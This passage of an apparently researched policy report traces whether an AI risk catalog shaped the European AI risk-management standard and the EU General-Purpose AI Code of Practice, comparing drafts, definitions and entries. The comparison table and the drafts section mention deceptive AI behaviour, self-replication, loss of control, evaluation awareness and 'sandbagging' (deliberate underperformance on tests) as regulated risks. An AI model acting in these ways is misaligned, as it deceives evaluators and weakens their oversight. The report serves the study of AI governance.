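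The new terms come from product safety. The drafters took their definitions of hazard, hazardous situation and risk from ISO/IEC Guide 51, a guide to writing about safety in standards, and "risk management file" from ISO 14971, the standard for medical devices. This fits WG 2's 2024 plan to borrow from the medical field. Given these sources, the format of Annex A is more likely to be modeled on product safety standards than on the catalog.

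#### Why a short annex suits the standard

The only reason ETUC gives for removing the list is lack of time, but the draft itself suggests why a few examples might be enough. It sets out a process in which providers must establish objective criteria for acceptable risk, without specifying acceptable levels. Providers must also identify hazards themselves, and the clause on this starts with the system's intended purpose, then covers foreseeable misuse and the system's characteristics before turning to hazards. A company that makes software for sorting job applications will find this procedure more useful than a long list of everything that can go wrong with AI.

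The standard treats countermeasures similarly. A clause of about five pages covers risk control, including a "hierarchy" for choosing between kinds of measure and checks that the chosen measures work. The catalog describes individual techniques, many of which make sense only for developers of large models. Its experimental measures would have been especially hard to include, because the drafters define the state of the art much as the Commission does.

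The standard's scope also narrowed. The original proposal was for organisations and individuals "providing, using, or being affected by" AI products, and it covered effects on the market and society. The 2026 draft is for organisations that provide AI systems, and it covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. General-purpose AI was not part of this round of work either, because the Commission had told JTC 21 in November 2024 that requirements for it would come later. Many of the catalog's entries on AI's agency or impact on society would not have fit this scope.

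Some of the catalog's subjects belong to other JTC 21 standards, since the committee has separate projects on cybersecurity, bias and dataset quality. In September 2025 ETUC reported that the group working on datasets had just assessed contributions on data poisoning, one of the catalog's risk sources. A search for the catalog's influence on European standards would have to include these documents as well as prEN 18228.

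### Why copied text would be hard to recognise

The table of contents is enough to compare the plan with the result, but checking whether anyone copied an entry requires the full text of Annex A, which is in the CEN-CENELEC draft that DIN sells from €173.40. A reader who found an example that matches a catalog entry would still have to rule out several other explanations for the match.

The drafters had PLOT4ai, the medical standards and their own knowledge of the field. Any competent list of AI hazards will include biased training data and attacks that fool a model with altered inputs, so finding these in Annex A would be very weak evidence that the drafters used the catalog. A lack of credit would not rule it out either, because the drafters name the source of each definition they borrow from another standard but need not do so for the catalog's public-domain text. Rewriting an entry as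 a chain from hazard to harm would also remove much of its original wording.

Features peculiar to the catalog, such as an unusual title, an identical sentence or a repeated mistake, would be better evidence. If the mislabelled entry "Release strategy disagreement between developers" appeared under countermeasures in a JTC 21 document, it would be hard to explain as a coincidence. A statement by one of the experts involved, or a dated submission from the Lab, would be stronger still.

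The contributions that WG 2 set aside are probably the most important missing evidence. They may or may not include entries by the Lab or by PLOT4ai's users. If the technical report appears with a long list of risks and countermeasures, it will be a much better place to look for the catalog's text than Annex A. But the Lab may have submitted entries before October 2024, so similar text in the report could come from those submissions rather than from the published catalog.

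A document request to the Commission may be another way to find out. JTC 21 sent the Commission a working version of the standard in early 2025, while the list was still meant to be an annex, and ETUC points out that the public can request Commission documents. It is unclear whether the Commission would release a confidential draft. In September 2025 the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, opened an inquiry into the Commission's handling of AI standards. According to the Ombudsman, the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory had complained about a lack of transparency and inclusiveness. The inquiry was still under way in May 2026, when the Ombudsman wrote to the Commission's president to arrange a meeting, as recorded in the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026).

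### The enquiry and what comes next

WG 2 finished the draft in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission for review. The draft reached the enquiry stage on 7 May 2026, almost 15 months after the original due date in CEN-CENELEC's project entry. Outsiders no longer need an expert to speak for them at this stage, because anyone in a member country can read the draft and comment through the national standards body. The Lab or any reader of the catalog could therefore propose more examples for Annex A.

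The German consultation that ended in November 2026 appears to have been part of this enquiry and not a second round on a revised text. DIN first issued CEN-CENELEC's draft in an English-only edition dated June 2026, which it later withdrew. The edition for the autumn consultation has the text in German and English, but the draft is still numbered prEN 18228:2026. DIN gives no reason for the new edition, but it was probably issued to add the German translation.

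If the enquiry succeeds, CEN and CENELEC can publish the standard without a formal vote under the exceptional measures of October 2025, as ETUC explained. That would leave less opportunity to expand Annex A. A negative vote would mean more drafting, but not necessarily a long delay. The companion standard on quality management failed its enquiry in January 2026, with 1,288 comments according to ETUC, but passed that July.

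CEN-CENELEC's entry gives 30 March 2027 as the publication date for the risk management standard, about eight months before the requirements for standalone high-risk systems take effect. The Commission must assess the standard and cite it in the Official Journal within that time for providers to have the presumption of conformity from the start.

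## Looking for the catalog in the Code of Practice and in later research

The catalog's influence is easier to look for in the Code of Practice than in the European standard, because the Code's drafters published three drafts as well as the final text. The final safety and security chapter covers many of the catalog's subjects in different words, and on some points it is further from the catalog than the first draft was.

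### How outside material reached the drafters

The drafting began with a public consultation in the summer of 2024. COMMUNIA's *Multi-stakeholder consultation future-proof AI Act trustworthy general-purpose AI* reproduces the consultation form, which had a section on the taxonomy of systemic risks and let respondents attach a document. The consultation closed on 18 September, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024), six weeks before the catalog appeared. The AI Standards Lab could have attached an unpublished version, but there is no public record that it did.

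The European Commission's *Have Your Say on Trustworthy General-Purpose AI* (2024) gives 25 August as the deadline for applying to take part in the drafting. Participants joined a plenary with four working groups. One dealt with transparency and copyright, and the other three dealt with how to identify and assess systemic risk, how to reduce it by technical means, and how companies should govern it. Independent experts chaired the groups and turned the submissions into a text. The final safety and security chapter names nine of these experts, none of whom co-wrote the catalog.

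Once the catalog was public, participants could bring it up in their feedback on each draft. Comments on the first draft were due by 28 November 2024, and comments on the third by 30 March 2025. Providers of general-purpose models also had their own workshops with the chairs, but the Lab is not a provider.

The drafters had a lot of other material to read, including nearly 430 submissions by the time of the first draft. In the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs warned that feedback included at that stage might not remain in the final Code.

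The evidence that the Lab took part still comes from San Joaquin and Gil, neither of whom mentions a working group or written comments. San Joaquin joined the Lab in the month applications to the plenary closed, so the timing fits. Ze Shen Chin, who co-wrote the catalog, turns research into standards text to support laws such as the AI Act, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's profile *Chin Ze Shen*, which does not mention the Code.

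COMMUNIA and the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, published their answers to the consultation, so readers can compare their requests with the result. A published submission from the Lab would allow the same comparison, especially if it quoted the catalog.

### The Code's lists of systemic risks

The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) divides its taxonomy into types, nature and sources of systemic risk. Companies that signed the Code would have had to treat six types as systemic. The final text has four "specified systemic risks", which every signatory must assess.

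| Type in the first draft | Treatment in the final chapter |
|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Specified risk |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | Specified risk |
| Loss of control | Specified risk |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Specified risk, renamed "harmful manipulation" |
| Automated AI research and development | A source of risk, partly covered under loss of control |
| Large-scale discrimination | An example to consider when looking for further risks |

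The drafters kept the same three groups of sources throughout. The first two are capabilities, or what a model can do, such as planning over long periods, and propensities, or what it tends to do, such as producing biased answers. The third group covers the model's circumstances, including its access to tools, the number of its users and how easily someone could remove its safeguards. The final chapter lists 37 sources, mostly in a few words each, compared with 109 in the catalog.

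The first draft defines sources as elements that "alone or in combination give rise to risks", which is almost the same as the catalog's definition. The match is weak evidence of copying, because Gipiškis and colleagues took their definition from an earlier source. The drafters could have found the same definition in ISO 31000, the general international standard on risk management.

#### The dispute over theoretical risks

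The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, objected that the first draft's list gave too much weight to theoretical safety risks, such as loss of control. Discrimination by automated systems, by contrast, already had a long record of real cases.

The Center for Data Innovation (2024) had made a related request during the consultation, asking the AI Office to separate actual from speculative risk when setting obligations and to make innovation and adoption the Code's core focus. Even if the two groups agreed that some risks were speculative, the digital rights group would have reason to want more attention to discrimination, while the think tank, which is concerned with innovation, would have reason to want fewer obligations overall.

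The drafters kept loss of control on the main list and removed large-scale discrimination, which was not what the Center for Democracy and Technology wanted. As a result, a company has to assess discrimination as a systemic risk only if its own analysis finds that the model poses that risk. For the four specified risks, signatories must define measurable tiers based largely on what the model can do, and include at least one tier that the model has not reached.

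The drafters did widen the list of other risks that companies must draw on in that analysis. It includes risks to non-discrimination, privacy and public mental health, as well as the concentration of power. It also includes child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent, which the first draft had left as an open question.

The catalog would not have settled this argument. It has unranked entries on bias and privacy as well as weapons and deceptive AI, so either side could have found support in it. The drafters had other precedents for the risks they kept. Chin's *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) notes that leading AI companies generally test for dangerous capabilities under their own safety frameworks, and that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, includes weapons, cyber threats and autonomous behaviour in its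 work.

### Six entries compared

The table sets six of the catalog's entries beside the closest text in the final chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*.

| Catalog entry | Closest text in the Code | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive behavior | Capabilities "to manipulate, persuade, or deceive" and a tendency to use them harmfully | Same idea |
| Self-proliferation | Capabilities to "self-replicate" | Same idea, different term |
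| Persuasive capabilities | Harmful manipulation | Same idea, but focused on large populations and powerful people |
| Limited coverage of capabilities evaluations | A duty to "minimise the risk of under-elicitation" | Same idea, turned into a duty |
| Staged release of model weights | "Staging the access to the model" | Same idea, similar wording |
| Self-preference bias in AI models | None in the appendix on evaluations | Nothing |

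Staged release is the closest match. The catalog describes giving trusted partners or the public access through an API, a controlled connection to a model that stays on the provider's computers, before releasing the model's weights for download. A neighbouring entry describes starting with a small group of users and adding more while watching for problems. The Code of Practice combines these steps in one example: limit API access to vetted users, expand it gradually in light of monitoring, and hold back the downloadable version at first. But the practice is older than both texts. OpenAI released its GPT-2 model in stages in 2019, and the catalog cites earlier research for both entries.

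The entry on limited evaluations matches the Code in more detail than the table suggests. According to the entry, a test can miss a dangerous ability because the ability is hard to assess, because checking for it costs too much, or because safety training makes the model refuse to answer. The Code addresses each problem. Evaluators must use state-of-the-art methods to draw out what the model can do, and they must have enough computing power and staff. They should also be able to find and fix refusals that make a model look less capable than it is, and have access to a version with as few safeguards as possible. An evaluator would know these problems from ordinary work, so the drafters did not need the catalog to find them.

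The catalog and the Code of Practice divide up deception, for example, in different ways. The catalog has separate entries for some causes of deceptive behaviour, such as deception being a strategy that helps the system reach its goal. The Code's drafters consider whether a model can deceive and whether it tends to, without sorting the causes. They list the tendency to "hallucinate", or make things up, separately. A drafter working from the catalog would have had to break up and rearrange its entries.

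#### Changes between the first draft and the final text

The changes made after November 2024 are a better test of influence than the final text alone, because by then the drafters had time to read the catalog. Some of them lead away from it:

- The first draft has "situational awareness" in its list of capabilities, which is also a heading in the catalog. The final chapter has "self-reasoning" instead, and explains it partly as a model's ability to know when someone is evaluating it.
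- The first draft sorts risks partly by intent and by who or what drives them, much like the catalog's proposed taxonomy in Appendix D. The final chapter drops both in favour of features such as how fast a risk develops and whether anyone can reverse the damage.

One change between the first draft of the Code and the final version matches an entry in the catalog. Under the first draft's paragraph on drawing out a model's capabilities, evaluators should avoid underestimating them. Under the final version, evaluators must also guard against deception by the model itself, such as "sandbagging", or deliberately doing badly on a test. The catalog covers this in its entry "Strategic underperformance on model evaluations". A comment based on the catalog could have prompted the addition, but the entry draws on published research that specialists in AI evaluation would probably have known.

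The drafters did not cite the catalog in the first draft's taxonomy of risks or in the final chapter's appendices on risks, evaluations and security. They gave few credits, but they did name one outside publication, a RAND report on securing model weights, as an example of guidance that companies can measure their security against. So they were willing to cite research that companies could use directly. The catalog's licence did not require a citation, but the lack of one is slight evidence that the catalog did not have an important role.

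### Obligations and descriptions

The catalog only describes measures, so the drafters would have had to write most of the Code themselves even if they had used the catalog heavily. They had to set out what companies will do, when, and what they will report to the AI Office.

The chapter requires a company evaluating a model to try at least as hard to draw out dangerous capabilities as the people who might misuse it. The drafters suggest giving evaluators at least 20 business days for most risks and methods. The catalog's entry on limited evaluations gives no such figure.

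The Code is less specific about safety measures. Signatories must choose measures that are appropriate and can withstand attacks, and the Code gives staged access as only one of eight examples. Text from the catalog would fit most naturally in this list, since each item briefly describes a technique without requiring it. But the items are much shorter than the catalog's entries, so they could contain little of its original wording.

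The Code's glossary defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology, "beyond best practice", whereas the Commission's definition for standards is based on accepted practice. The Code's definition is therefore another possible basis for using the catalog's experimental measures, as is the last of the Code's examples, "other emerging safety mitigations".

Companies can also use the catalog without help from the drafters. The Code requires signatories to gather information about each systemic risk and suggests literature reviews as one method. A safety team could include the catalog in such a review. The first draft went a little further, suggesting that the Code could refer companies to "risk registers" and other sources that change over time.

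### Later work by the authors and others

Two of the catalog's authors, Gipiškis and Chin, later co-wrote *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice Safety and Security Measures* (2025) with Lily Stelling, Mick Yang and others. The paper compares the Code's third draft with what AI companies were already doing or promising. For each measure in the draft's safety and security section, it collects relevant passages from the public documents of more than a dozen companies, including safety frameworks and the model cards that accompany new models.

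They found relevant passages from at least five companies for most of the measures. They caution that their report is not evidence of legal compliance and takes no position on what the Code or the companies' policies should say. A passage can be relevant to a measure but fall short of it, and a company may not keep a promise it has published.

The study could have helped the drafters answer complaints that the measures were unrealistic. It came out in April 2025, after comments on the third draft closed but before the final version. It shows that two of the catalog's authors were following the Code closely, but it started from the drafters' list of measures, so it is not evidence that the drafters had used the catalog.

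The clearest documented use of the catalog by others is in the AI Risk Repository, a public database run by MIT researchers. They added the paper through expert consultation, extracted its risks and sorted them under the repository's categories of cause and subject. Gipiškis and colleagues had already named the repository as the work most similar to their own, and considered its "risks" equivalent to their risk sources.

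The catalog's inclusion in the database shows that specialists thought it worth preserving and comparing with other lists. Drafters could also find one of its risks there without opening the paper. Inclusion does not show that the catalog had any effect on EU rules, and a citation by the AI Office or another official body would be much better evidence of influence on policy.

Chin's 2025 paper, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, describes six catastrophic risks along seven dimensions, including intent and reach, and traces step by step how a hazard could lead to harm. The catalog's entries usually cover only the start of that path. Companies that sign the Code must do similar work, developing scenarios for each systemic risk and modeling how it could come about. Chin also mentions the Code's four specified risks, but he helped write the catalog,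 so the paper continues the authors' own work and is not evidence that others had adopted the catalog.
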